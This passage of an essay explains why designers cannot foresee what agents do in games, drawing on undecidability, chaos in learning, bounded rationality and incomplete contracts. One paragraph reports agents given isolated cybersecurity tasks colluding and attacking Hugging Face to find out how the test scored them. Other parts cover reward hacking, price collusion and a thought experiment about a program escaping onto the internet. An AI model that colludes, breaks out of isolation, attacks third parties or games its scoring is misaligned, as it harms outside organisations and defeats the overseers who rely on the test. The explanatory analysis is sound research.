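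These agents' training text surely included a good deal of economics, so they did not have to discover retaliation by trial and error. The result is therefore less remarkable as a case of learning, but more relevant to a shop that wants to use a language model to set its prices. The wording of a model's instructions also gives designers a new way to cause collusion by accident. The owner of a Q-learning program can list its settings, but nobody can list every phrase that might make a language model more or less willing to undercut a rival.

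### A maze builder with a favourite

In the pricing experiments, cooperation was profitable because the programs met repeatedly. A designer can also use the reward to give two agents a common interest, as in PAIRED, a method Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020. They wanted a program that would build training environments, such as mazes, for another agent. If the program were rewarded whenever the agent failed, the program could wall off the maze's exit, and the agent would learn nothing.

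PAIRED uses two agents to solve mazes made by a builder. The protagonist is the one the designers want to train, and the antagonist tries the same mazes. The builder's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. An impossible maze gives 0 − 0 = 0, and a maze both agents solve gives 1 − 1 = 0. If the antagonist succeeds 90% of the time and the protagonist 20%, the builder receives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. This reward was meant to make the builder look for mazes that the antagonist could already solve but the protagonist found difficult, then move on to harder ones as the protagonist improved.

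This reward makes the builder favour the antagonist, regardless of why the antagonist does better. Suppose the antagonist usually turns left first, the protagonist turns right, and there is time to explore only one side. The builder can put the exit on the left and get as much reward as it would from a maze that required real skill. The builder and the antagonist can work together like this without planning or communicating, because the same difference in scores rewards them both.

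The protagonist can disrupt the cooperation between the builder and the other agent by learning to turn left, but only if it reaches the exit often enough to be rewarded for doing so. Otherwise, the gap between the two agents' scores can persist while the protagonist learns little. Designers could weaken the cooperation by always comparing the higher score with the lower one, regardless of which agent earned it, so that the builder would not always benefit from helping the same agent. They had assumed that the gap would measure what the protagonist still had to learn, much as designers of other misspecified rewards trusted a convenient score.

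### A group nobody assembled

In July 2026, OpenAI gave many agents separate cybersecurity tasks, intending them to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them made contact, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed a group with shared aims. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to find out how the test scored them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so a general way to cheat would have helped them all. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. METR, which evaluates AI systems, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and warns that these agents were often unreliable, so some of the detailed counts are approximate.

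Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote afterwards that she had wrongly assumed at the start that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one had started several helpers, and that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. The size of the group and the agents' willingness to help one another surprised her. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by accepting experiments so that the others could learn from the result. Retaliation and repayment do not explain this well, because an agent whose run has ended can't receive a favour in return. The agents may have treated the group's success as their own, or carried over habits of teamwork from training, but the investigation did not test either explanation.

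## What mathematics says about predicting a game from its rules

Most of the designers in these cases were surprised even though they had the complete rules. They had limited time, but mathematicians have proved that for some games even unlimited time isn't enough to work out everything that can happen from the rules. They have also proved that some games that can be worked out would take far too long. These proofs rest on assumptions that many real games don't meet.

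### No checker for every program

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always give the right answer. A programmer could use it inside a second program, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text as input. The second program then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When the second program is given its own text, the checker's answer is therefore wrong either way, so a checker that is always right can't exist.

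Running a program cannot show that it will never stop, because a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no procedure gives the right answer in every case.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof, which turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Suppose a designer had a tool that could tell, for any game program, whether a player can ever score more than 1,000 points. Given a program that may or may not halt, the designer could write a game that runs it and, if it finishes, awards the player 2,000 points. A player can score more than 1,000 points in this game only if the program halts, so the tool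 would solve the halting problem.

The theorem rules out a tool that is right about every program, but not one that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know" and is right whenever it answers "yes" or "no". It also does not apply to questions with a time limit. For example, a designer can find out whether a particular sequence of button presses earns 1,000 points within an hour by entering the sequence and running the game for an hour.

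Both proofs also assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program with 300 bits of memory and no outside input has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, we can therefore always find out whether it halts. But 300 bits can store only about 37 characters of text, and 2³⁰⁰ is already about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

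### A computer made of Magic cards

The halting problem arises in an ordinary card game. *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) describes a Turing machine built from *Magic* cards. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol at a time. A fixed table of instructions determines what the head writes in place of that symbol, whether it moves left or right, and whether the machine changes its internal state. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation, given the right starting symbols on the tape. The paper uses a small universal machine with two states and 18 symbols.

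*Magic* doesn't track which cards are next to each other, so the construction encodes the tape in the properties of creatures. Each creature is one square of the tape, and its type stands for the symbol on that square. An Aetherborn is symbol 1, for example, and a Sliver is symbol 18. The creature's toughness gives its distance from the head, starting at two for the square under the head and increasing by one with each square away from it. Green creatures are to the left of the head and white ones to the right.

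One step of the computation goes as follows:

1. A player, Alice, has to cast a card that lowers every creature's toughness by two for the turn. This kills only the creature under the head.
2. The death triggers one of 36 cards that contain the instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. One of them has the effect "whenever an Aetherborn dies, create a white Sliver", which means that the machine replaces symbol 1 with symbol 18 and moves left.
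3. Two more cards raise the toughness of every white creature by one and lower that of every green creature by one. The nearest green creature now has a toughness of two, so the head has moved one square to the left.

The instruction cards do not normally mention Aetherborn or Slivers, so the researchers used other cards to change their wording. To switch between the machine's two states, they used a rule that makes cards temporarily cease to exist, so that only one set of instructions is active at a time.

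If the machine halts, it creates a blue creature. Alice then has a creature of every colour, and one of the cards she is forced to cast wins her the game. If the machine never halts, the game goes on forever, which is a draw under *Magic*'s rules. A procedure that could tell from any position whether Alice wins could therefore solve the halting problem. The result is undecidable even though the players have no decisions left to make and nothing is hidden or left to chance. An earlier version by Churchill needed four players who accepted every effect that a card said they "may" use. The 2019 version needs two players and a 60-card deck that is legal in the Legacy tournament format.

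The proof assumes that players can have any number of creatures with any toughness, and can play for as long as the computation takes, although a tournament judge would probably stop them for slow play. It also requires players to write any number they choose in standard binary notation. Otherwise, two players could compete to name the larger number, and no procedure could always work out even the next position.

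No single procedure can predict the outcome of every *Magic* position, but most positions that people reach may well be easy to predict. Skullclamp's effect on a creature with a toughness of one, for example, was clear without a theorem. The result is informative because *Magic*'s designers were not trying to build a computer. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) makes the same claim for a newer card game from Riot Games.

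Churchill and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that no procedure can always tell whether two strategies for *Magic* are equivalent. A designer who has banned one strategy therefore can't rely on a program to recognise every equivalent one.

### Finite games that take too long

Most games can't contain a Turing machine, because they have a limited number of positions. If such a game has no chance or hidden information, anyone can in principle solve it by working backwards from the final positions. A position is won if some move leads to one that is lost for the opponent. This is easy for tic-tac-toe, which has 765 positions, but chess has roughly 10⁴⁷. A computer that processed 10¹⁸ positions a second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years, more than 200 billion times the age of the universe.

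However, the number of positions alone doesn't make a game hard. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel points out that nim can have more possible moves than chess and yet has a very easy winning strategy. In nim, two players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Instead of searching through positions, a player writes the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and moves so that every column contains an even number of ones. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, or 011, 100 and 101, the right move is to reduce the 3 to 1. Fraenkel suggests that chess may also have an easy strategy that we haven't found.

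To show that a game is hard, mathematicians have to rule out every such shortcut, which they do for families of problems of increasing size. Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. *Regular Boardgames* (2017) explains that in this version the board can be any size, the pieces can start anywhere, and the question is whether the first player can force a win. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) credits J. M. Robson with the same result for Go in 1983 and checkers in 1984.

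EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows at most exponentially with the problem's size, *n*. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, eventually far exceeds polynomial growth, such as *n*³. The two are about equal at *n* = 10 (1,024 and 1,000 steps), but at *n* = 60, 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁸ and *n*³ is 216,000. Generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is in the class and that every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. Some problems in EXPTIME are known to need exponential time, so generalised chess does too. This result is unusual because most claims that a problem is hard depend on a conjecture. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey, calls this result one of the few true lower bounds in the field.

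The theorem applies only to the general version. It sets no minimum time for solving chess on the usual board, because that is a single problem with a fixed answer. It also concerns only the hardest positions of each size, and most others could be easy. A generalised game that must end within a moderate number of moves is often complete for a different class, PSPACE, whose problems need only a moderate amount of memory. Nobody has proved that solving such games takes exponential time, though most computer scientists expect that it does.

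Even a game with simple rules can provably take exponential time to solve. One example is Linear Chess, described in *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), which is played on a single row of pieces. Fights occur only where the two sides meet. If the two pieces there are of the same sex, the weak side loses the fight. Otherwise, the other side loses. The winner then replaces the beaten piece with one of its own, chosen from a table of permitted replacements.

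### Finding an equilibrium

If players are good enough, a designer might be able to calculate where they will end up without working out how they learn. Economists often assume that the players will reach an equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose their moves at random. But his proof does not give a fast way to find one.

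Finding one belongs to a class of problems called PPAD, which *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) describes in terms of following paths. In these problems, arrows connect a huge number of points, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. You are given a point where one path begins and have to find an end of some path. There must be one, since a path that never branches and has only finitely many points to visit can't go on forever or run into itself. But with 2¹⁰⁰ points, following the arrows could take about 10³⁰ steps. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in this class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

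Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players, and others soon extended the result to fewer players. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, prove it for two players, where the game is a table of payoffs.

This result is weaker than the one for chess because nobody has proved that PPAD problems take a long time to solve. Computer scientists believe they do because no one has found a fast method despite much effort. The result also doesn't cover two-player games in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. For those games, a computer can find an equilibrium quickly from the payoff table. That doesn't help much with chess, whose payoff table would need a row for every complete strategy.

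Chen and colleagues showed that even close approximations to an equilibrium are hard to find in the worst case, unless every problem in PPAD is easy. They reached a similar conclusion for games with small random changes to their payoffs, so the difficulty does not depend on the payoffs having exact, improbable values. If a designer's computers can't find an equilibrium of a large game, we have little reason to expect that players will always find one.

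### Systems that have to be run

Another way to predict what a game will do is to run it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that for many systems there is no quicker method. If a system is computationally irreducible, the only way to find its state after a million steps is to work through all of them.

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules soon settle into a steady or repeating pattern. Some produce what looks like random noise, and others produce a mixture of order and noise. Wolfram conjectured from computer experiments that most rules of the last two kinds are irreducible.

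In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) used the same idea to define emergence. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if someone who knows the rules and the starting conditions can derive it, but only by simulating the system. His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

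Some patterns in Life are easy to predict. A glider, made of five living cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so on an empty grid it will have moved 250,000 cells after a million steps. The R pentomino, also five cells, grows irregularly and throws off gliders. Bedau asks whether it grows forever. It settles down after 1,103 steps, but the only known way to find this out was to run it. Life can also contain a universal Turing machine, so no procedure can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever stabilise.

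By Bedau's definition, as by Juul's, climbing walls with mines in *Deus Ex* is not emergent. Bedau insists that his definition isn't about human limits, since a being with unlimited knowledge would still have to simulate. Critics doubt this, and *Strengthening Weak Emergence* mentions the objection that needing a simulation is a fact about what we can know rather than about the system. The dispute is hard to settle because, as with the R pentomino, the failure to find a shortcut is some evidence that none exists but not a proof.

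### Predicting less, further ahead

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replied that people rarely want to know the state of every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they looked for simpler rules that describe the original system's behaviour on a larger scale. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and checked whether some rule correctly predicted the blocks' values. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules.

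Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that if we divide the row into blocks of three cells, and call a block black only if all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, in which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. One step for the blocks corresponds to three steps for the cells. A solid stretch of 3,000 black cells that lines up with the blocks is 1,000 blocks long, and it loses a block at each end at each block step. We can calculate, without running the rule, that it will be gone after 500 block steps, or 1,500 cell steps, but we still can't tell where the smaller specks of black will be.

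Their evidence is weaker for systems proven to be irreducible. They knew of such a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110. Its one simple large-scale description depends on a pattern of five cells that the rule never creates, so the only prediction is that the pattern will be absent after the first step. They could not show that rule 146 is irreducible. They built an irreducible system with a predictable part, but only by running an irreducible rule and a simple one side by side.

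Even so, their general point holds for many games, since a designer can often predict how long a match will last without predicting individual moves. Exploits are harder to predict, because a method that predicts averages by discarding small details may discard the particular sequence of moves an exploit depends on. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents were highly predictable, but they did not indicate that an opponent could beat it by surrounding a ring of its stones.

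### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

When players learn, a designer has to predict how their strategies will change as well as how the game works. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players learning rock-paper-scissors by reinforcement. Let *x*ᵢ be how often the first player chooses move *i*. In their model, this frequency changes at the rate

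d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ × (average payoff of move *i* − the player's overall average payoff).

If a player chooses scissors 20% of the time, and scissors has an average payoff of 0.3 while the player's overall average is 0.1, the frequency of scissors rises at a rate of 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.04 per unit of time. The second player learns in the same way, and the two keep adjusting to each other.

With the usual scoring, in which a tie is worth nothing, both players' strategies cycled in regular patterns instead of settling at the equilibrium. When a tie instead gave one player 0.25 points and took 0.25 from the other, the strategies became chaotic from some starting points, meaning that two nearly identical starts soon led to completely different behaviour. From other starting points, the strategies stayed regular. The two kinds of starting point lie so close together that nobody can tell by looking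 which kind a particular one is.

In a chaotic system, a small error *d* grows on average to about *d*e^(*Lt*) after a time *t*, where *L* is the growth rate. If *D* is the largest error you can tolerate, your forecast is useful until

*T* = ln(*D*/*d*)/*L*.

Suppose the error grows exponentially at a rate of *L* = 0.1 per round, you know the players' strategies to within 0.000001, and you can tolerate an error of 0.1. Then *T*, the number of rounds you can forecast, is ln(100,000)/0.1, or about 115. Measuring the strategies a thousand times more accurately adds ln(1,000)/0.1, or about 69 rounds. To forecast 1,000 rounds ahead, you would need to know the strategies to within about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The formula is only a guide, because errors grow faster at some times than at others and stop growing exponentially once they are large.

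Sato and colleagues measured growth rates of up to about 0.05 with ties worth 0.25, and 0.06 with ties worth 0.5. These rates are per unit of continuous time, so we can't convert them directly into rounds. The long-run average payoff was still predictable. Even when strategies were chaotic, each player earned the same on average as at the equilibrium, though with larger swings along the way.

The model simplifies learning by assuming that both players use the same simple rule, forget nothing, and change their strategies smoothly without random variation. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017), which found chaos even when each player has only two moves, notes that people might change how they learn as a game goes on. Sato's group argued that chaos still deserves attention because a player could notice and exploit any regular pattern in an opponent's learning. Such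 a pattern is therefore unlikely to last between intelligent players, who would find little to exploit in chaotic learning.

### Games with fifty moves

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether chaos is typical. They generated two-player games at random, with 50 moves for each player, instead of choosing a game that they knew would behave strangely. Each player keeps a score *Q*ᵢ for every move and updates it after each step:

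new *Q*ᵢ = (1 − α) × old *Q*ᵢ + average payoff of move *i* against the opponent's current strategy.

The player then chooses move *i* with probability proportional to e^(β*Q*ᵢ). A larger α makes the player forget faster, and a larger β makes the player more strongly favour the best-scoring moves. With α = 0.01, a payoff from 100 steps ago still has about 37% of its original weight.

Learning usually settled down when players forgot quickly and one player's gain was close to the other's loss, but it usually didn't when players had long memories and unrelated payoffs. In the most chaotic games, a typical move was almost never played for long periods, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly became popular. The earlier study found chaos in rock-paper-scissors even though one player's gain was exactly the other's loss. Its players never forgot anything (α = 0), so the two results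 don't conflict.

Galla and Farmer compared their settings with experiments on human players and concluded that real decisions may well fall in or near the chaotic range. Most of those experiments used games with few moves, so the conclusion is a guess for larger games. They also conjectured that some games are impossible to learn by any method. Random payoffs are a poor model of designed games, because designers usually give similar moves similar effects.

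Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that the range of settings in which learning settles shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, used the same kind of learning rule as the rock-paper-scissors study. They proved that learning under this rule can simulate a computer, and that no procedure can decide in every case whether such learners will reach an equilibrium.

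Galla and Farmer's results let a designer estimate from a game's payoffs and the players' memory whether learning is likely to settle, even if the designer can't forecast the strategies themselves. In a different model, *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives an example in which learning settles when players adjust slowly and becomes unstable or chaotic when they adjust faster, and the designer of a training program can set that speed.

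### Choosing a game that can be analysed

The main objection to drawing practical lessons from these theorems is that most of them concern worst cases. Designers can avoid releasing a game that contains a Turing machine. If they limit a match to 300 turns, each with a time limit, they know that it will end. If they reward a boat only for changes in its distance along the course, with no discounting, they can prove in one line that it gains nothing by circling.

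Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to AI systems in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can tell for every possible AI model whether its outputs meet a given standard. They conclude that developers should build models whose design guarantees that they meet the standard, rather than try to check arbitrary models afterwards. They also want a guarantee that the model always stops after a finite number of steps, which a time limit can provide. Guaranteeing good outputs is harder because it requires a precise definition of "good", the same difficulty that designers have with scores.

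Restrictions can also make learning more predictable. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies players who learn from noisy information. In strongly monotone games, roughly those where the players' incentives always pull them back towards a single equilibrium, the players may keep wandering away from it, but they always return to its neighbourhood and spend most of their time there. The researchers also estimated how long a return takes. In other games, all of these guarantees can fail.

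The objection is right about most of the surprises that designers have reported. Anyone could confirm the Skullclamp, box-surfing and CoastRunners lagoon strategies in minutes once someone had thought of them. None depended on undecidable questions or astronomically long calculations, so Turing's work does not excuse designers for missing them.

But restrictions can make a game less enjoyable, and designers can't always tell whether their rules are restrictive enough to keep a game predictable. *Magic* might be easier to analyse without cards that rewrite other cards, but players enjoy strange cards. The game has more than 20,000 cards, and Churchill and colleagues could only conjecture that a procedure can always work out the next position after a legal move. The difficulties also arise outside contrived cases, as the results on slightly altered payoffs and randomly generated games show.

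A proof also covers only the property that somebody thought to state. Engineers use formal verification to prove such properties of real programs. OpenAI's researchers might have proved that no seeker in their hide-and-seek game could move a ramp that the hiders had locked. The proof would have been correct, and the seekers would still have reached the fort by box surfing.

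## Why a designer cannot list what a better player will do

OpenAI's researchers would have had to think of box surfing before they could try to prove it impossible, and a faster computer would not have helped them think of it. Surprises like this depend more on how people search for possibilities than on what a machine can compute.

### The options a person considers

In the economic theory of the 1950s, a rational person knew every available option, every outcome it might have, and how good each outcome would be. Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected that there was no evidence that people work all this out when a choice is at all complicated. He also pointed out that the theory did not allow for "unanticipated consequences".

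Simon distinguished all the options open to a person from the smaller set the person considers. People choose from the smaller set and often take the first option that seems good enough. This view became known as bounded rationality, a term Simon first used in 1957, according to Competition Policy International.

He tested the idea on two middlegame chess positions. The next 16 moves, eight by each player, could go in about 10²⁴ different ways, or roughly 32 legal moves a turn. He looked for clearly won positions and then for moves that might lead to them, which left fewer than 100 variations to examine in each position.

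A chess player can ignore nearly all the possibilities because one good move is enough. Simon noted that someone who only distinguishes satisfactory results from unsatisfactory ones gains nothing by searching further after finding a satisfactory option. But a designer who wants to rule out exploits has to be right about every strategy, including those that never came to mind. After checking 100 strategies and finding them all harmless, the designer still knows little about the next one.

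### Merton's five reasons

In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate actions so often have consequences nobody anticipated. He gave five reasons, most of which have parallels in game design.

The most obvious reason is ignorance. Merton pointed out that people can't always fix this by learning more, because learning takes time and energy that they need for other things. The researchers whose StarCraft agents ran off the battlefield had little reason to spend a week studying what happened at the edge of the map.

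Designers also miss strategies through error, especially by assuming that what worked before will work again. CoastRunners' score had always gone up when people raced well, so OpenAI's researchers expected it to do the same for an agent. Skullclamp's developers seem to have relied on what they had learned about an earlier version of the card.

Merton called his third reason the "imperious immediacy of interest," meaning that people want the intended result so much that they don't consider what else their action will do. The hide-and-seek researchers wanted to give the hiders a head start and apparently overlooked that hiders could push frozen seekers around.

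Merton's fourth reason, basic values, applies less often. It covers people who act because their values demand it, regardless of the consequences. Harvey Smith valued players' freedom in *Deus Ex*, but he thought about the exploits it would bring and accepted them.

Finally, a public prediction can become false because it changes what people do. If a studio announces that one deck of cards will dominate a tournament, players will bring decks that beat it.

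In Simon's account, a designer's list of possibilities is short because time is limited. Two of the causes Merton names, error and immediate interest, help explain why certain possibilities are missing from it. Hiring more testers should reduce ignorance, but testers who share the designer's assumptions will probably make the same errors.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A designer also cannot list what a better player will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, calls this difficulty Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge. When Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence, his editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

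*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains the idea using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves, though they could still be fairly confident that it would win.

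Suppose you can guess Deep Blue's next move half the time. If each guess is independent, your chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in a trillion, but you might still be 99% sure that it will beat you.

You can't predict the outcome of a game just from your forecast of each move. Imagine playing against a program called RandomBlue that chooses each move at random, using the probabilities you would have given to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. Your expectations about the next move are identical for the two programs. But if you give a total probability of 5% to serious blunders on every turn, RandomBlue has only a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without one. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that it has found something you missed and expect to do worse than before, whereas the same move from RandomBlue makes you expect to win sooner.

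Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that a designer who builds an agent more capable than themselves has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

### Where the argument stops

The Deep Blue argument applies only when a person predicts exact moves without help. If the program used no random numbers, someone with a copy could run it on the current position to see its move. They would then play as well as Deep Blue, as the argument requires, but only by using Deep Blue. The attackers that beat KataGo similarly used its network to predict its replies.

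A designer can still know that some outcomes are out of a player's reach. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Yudkowsky adds that even a tic-tac-toe program runs on a physical computer, and imagines one that turns some of its transistors into a radio and gets onto the internet. There is some precedent for this in the evolved oscillator that turned out to be a radio receiver, which also went beyond the problem its designers thought they had set. A designer who knows the rules of a game may therefore not know everything the machine running it can do.

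A person can predict some of a stronger player's moves without being equally skilled. A club player can often guess a grandmaster's favourite opening, and Shin Jin-seo studied KataGo for months before their match. A designer has less information to base predictions on when the player is less familiar.

Many of the agents that surprised their designers were not strong players. The CoastRunners boat drove in circles while on fire, and any of the researchers could have raced better. Yudkowsky accepts that an agent that is less capable overall can still surprise people if it searches a part of the game that they find hard to search, and he thinks most anecdotes about surprising AI fit this description. Simon's distinction explains these cases better than superior intelligence does, because the winning strategy was not among those the designers considered.

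Yudkowsky separates these cases from a stronger kind of unpredictability, in which people would not recognise a plan as good even if they saw it. Someone from the 11th century could not tell from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would cool a house, because they would not know the physics. Few of the strategies in these games were like this. Smith understood mine climbing as soon as he knew of it. The StarCraft agents' departure comes closer, because a researcher who did not know about the takeover would have seen only a team running away.

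The forecast of the winner can be wrong too. Almost anyone would have expected KataGo to defeat an opponent that amateurs could beat, but KataGo lost. Expecting the stronger player to win assumes that it is strong in the positions that will actually come up. For a trained agent, the outcome we can best predict is a high score, which in CoastRunners was not the same as winning the race.

### Adding an event to the list

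Economists have tried to describe exactly what changes when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. In standard decision theory, a person lists all the possible events and gives them probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the designer of a boat race lists three things a trained agent might do: finish the race (60%), crash (30%), or stay at the start (10%).

When the agent sets off, the designer can cross out the third event. Bayes' rule then divides each remaining probability by their total, 0.9, so finishing rises to about 67% and crashing to 33%. Further evidence can remove more events or shift probability between them, but it can't add one, as Karni and Vierø (2010) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Updating therefore can't lead this designer to consider that the boat might circle in a lagoon for points.

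Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for what to do when the idea arrives some other way. The new event takes its probability from all the old ones in proportion, so that the ratios between the old events stay the same. If the new event has probability δ, an old event with probability *p* now has

new *p* = (1 − δ) × old *p*.

The table applies this rule to the boat race for two values of δ.

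| Event | Before | After, δ = 0.2 | After, δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the race | 60% | 48% | 18% |
| Crash | 30% | 24% | 9% |
| Stay at the start | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Circle for points | not listed | 20% | 70% |

Finishing remains twice as likely as crashing and six times as likely as staying at the start. If the designer later rules out circling, Bayes' rule restores the original 60%, 30% and 10%, which is why Karni and Vierø call their rule reverse Bayesianism.

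The rule does not determine δ. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, quote Karni and Vierø's statement that their theory "does not predict the probability of the new events". Both columns of the table are consistent with the rule, yet a designer who believed the first might leave the score unchanged, while one who believed the second would certainly change it.

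The ratios may also need to change. A designer who learns that a boat can score by circling also learns that the score rewards things other than racing, which should make finishing less likely relative to crashing. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) handles this by separating the step in which the list grows from the step in which the person learns from evidence in the ordinary way. The ratios stay fixed in the first step but can change in the second. In practice the two steps usually happen together, since a designer who watches a video of the boat circling learns at once that it can happen and that it did. Chakravarty and colleagues mention an experiment with results consistent with the rule, and a critique of how much the theory implies about observable choices.

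### Known actions with unknown effects

Karni and Vierø distinguish learning of a new action or consequence from learning that a known action can lead to a known consequence. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and yellow fever, but did not know that the bowls could help spread the disease.

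Many unplanned strategies in games depend on missing links of this kind. The *Deus Ex* team knew that players could stick mines to walls and that they might want to leave a level, but had not linked the two. Even a designer who has listed every action and consequence has many links to consider. In Karni and Vierø's framework, a complete description of the world specifies which consequence follows from each action. With ten actions and four possible consequences, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, such descriptions.

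Chakravarty and colleagues ask what else a person needs to know to work out all the new probabilities. If the effects of different actions are independent, it is enough to know the probability of the newly discovered effect. Suppose a designer believes that tactic A never crashes the program and that tactic B crashes it 30% of the time, then learns that A crashes it 10% of the time. If the crashes are independent, there is a 3% chance that both tactics cause one. But if the same faulty code causes both, the chance could be as high as 10%. Glitches in the same program often have a common cause, so designers can't safely assume independence.

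A designer who expects surprises can add "something else" to the list of what players might do. Karni and Vierø (2016) modelled people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine, and who assign these a probability and a value. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) considers a person who keeps encountering new kinds of object. If players found an unlisted exploit within a month of release in nine of a studio's last ten games, 90% would be a sensible starting estimate for the next game. That estimate is a good reason to keep programmers available after release, but they can't use it to work out which rule to change.

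### Contracts with gaps

Lawyers and economists have a similar problem with contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. This seemingly complete agreement doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. A complete contract would specify what the seller receives for every possible action in every possible situation, and nobody writes such contracts.

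A reward function is meant to guide an agent as a complete contract would guide the seller, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that it falls short for much the same reasons that contracts do. Designers can't think of everything. They may decide that covering another case is not worth the effort, as Smith's team did with some exploits. Some of what they want can't be measured, just as a court can't enforce a term that nobody can verify. For example, the people who judged whether a simulated claw had grasped an object saw it from only one camera. Designers may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later and revise the reward then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to large language models, and adds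 that human values are hard to translate into a reward even for situations the designer has foreseen.

Law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. A court can read into the contract that the peas must be edible, and the seller probably knew that anyway. A seller who ignores customary terms may also lose future business. Someone hired to race a boat would know, even without a contract, that they should try to finish. The CoastRunners agent had no way to learn this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI that can work out the implied terms of its instructions from the surrounding culture and law.

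The comparison between a program and a human worker has a weak point. A worker brings their own interests to the job, whereas a program has no goal until its designer supplies one, so it might seem to have no reason to look for loopholes. One reply is that the program pursues the reward as written. Once that reward differs from what the designer wants, the program and the designer are in a contest, even if the program is very simple.

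A player can understand a game's unwritten rules and still break them. The players who climbed the endless staircase in *Super Mario 64* backwards knew it was there to block anyone who hadn't collected enough stars.

### Are AI systems unpredictable?

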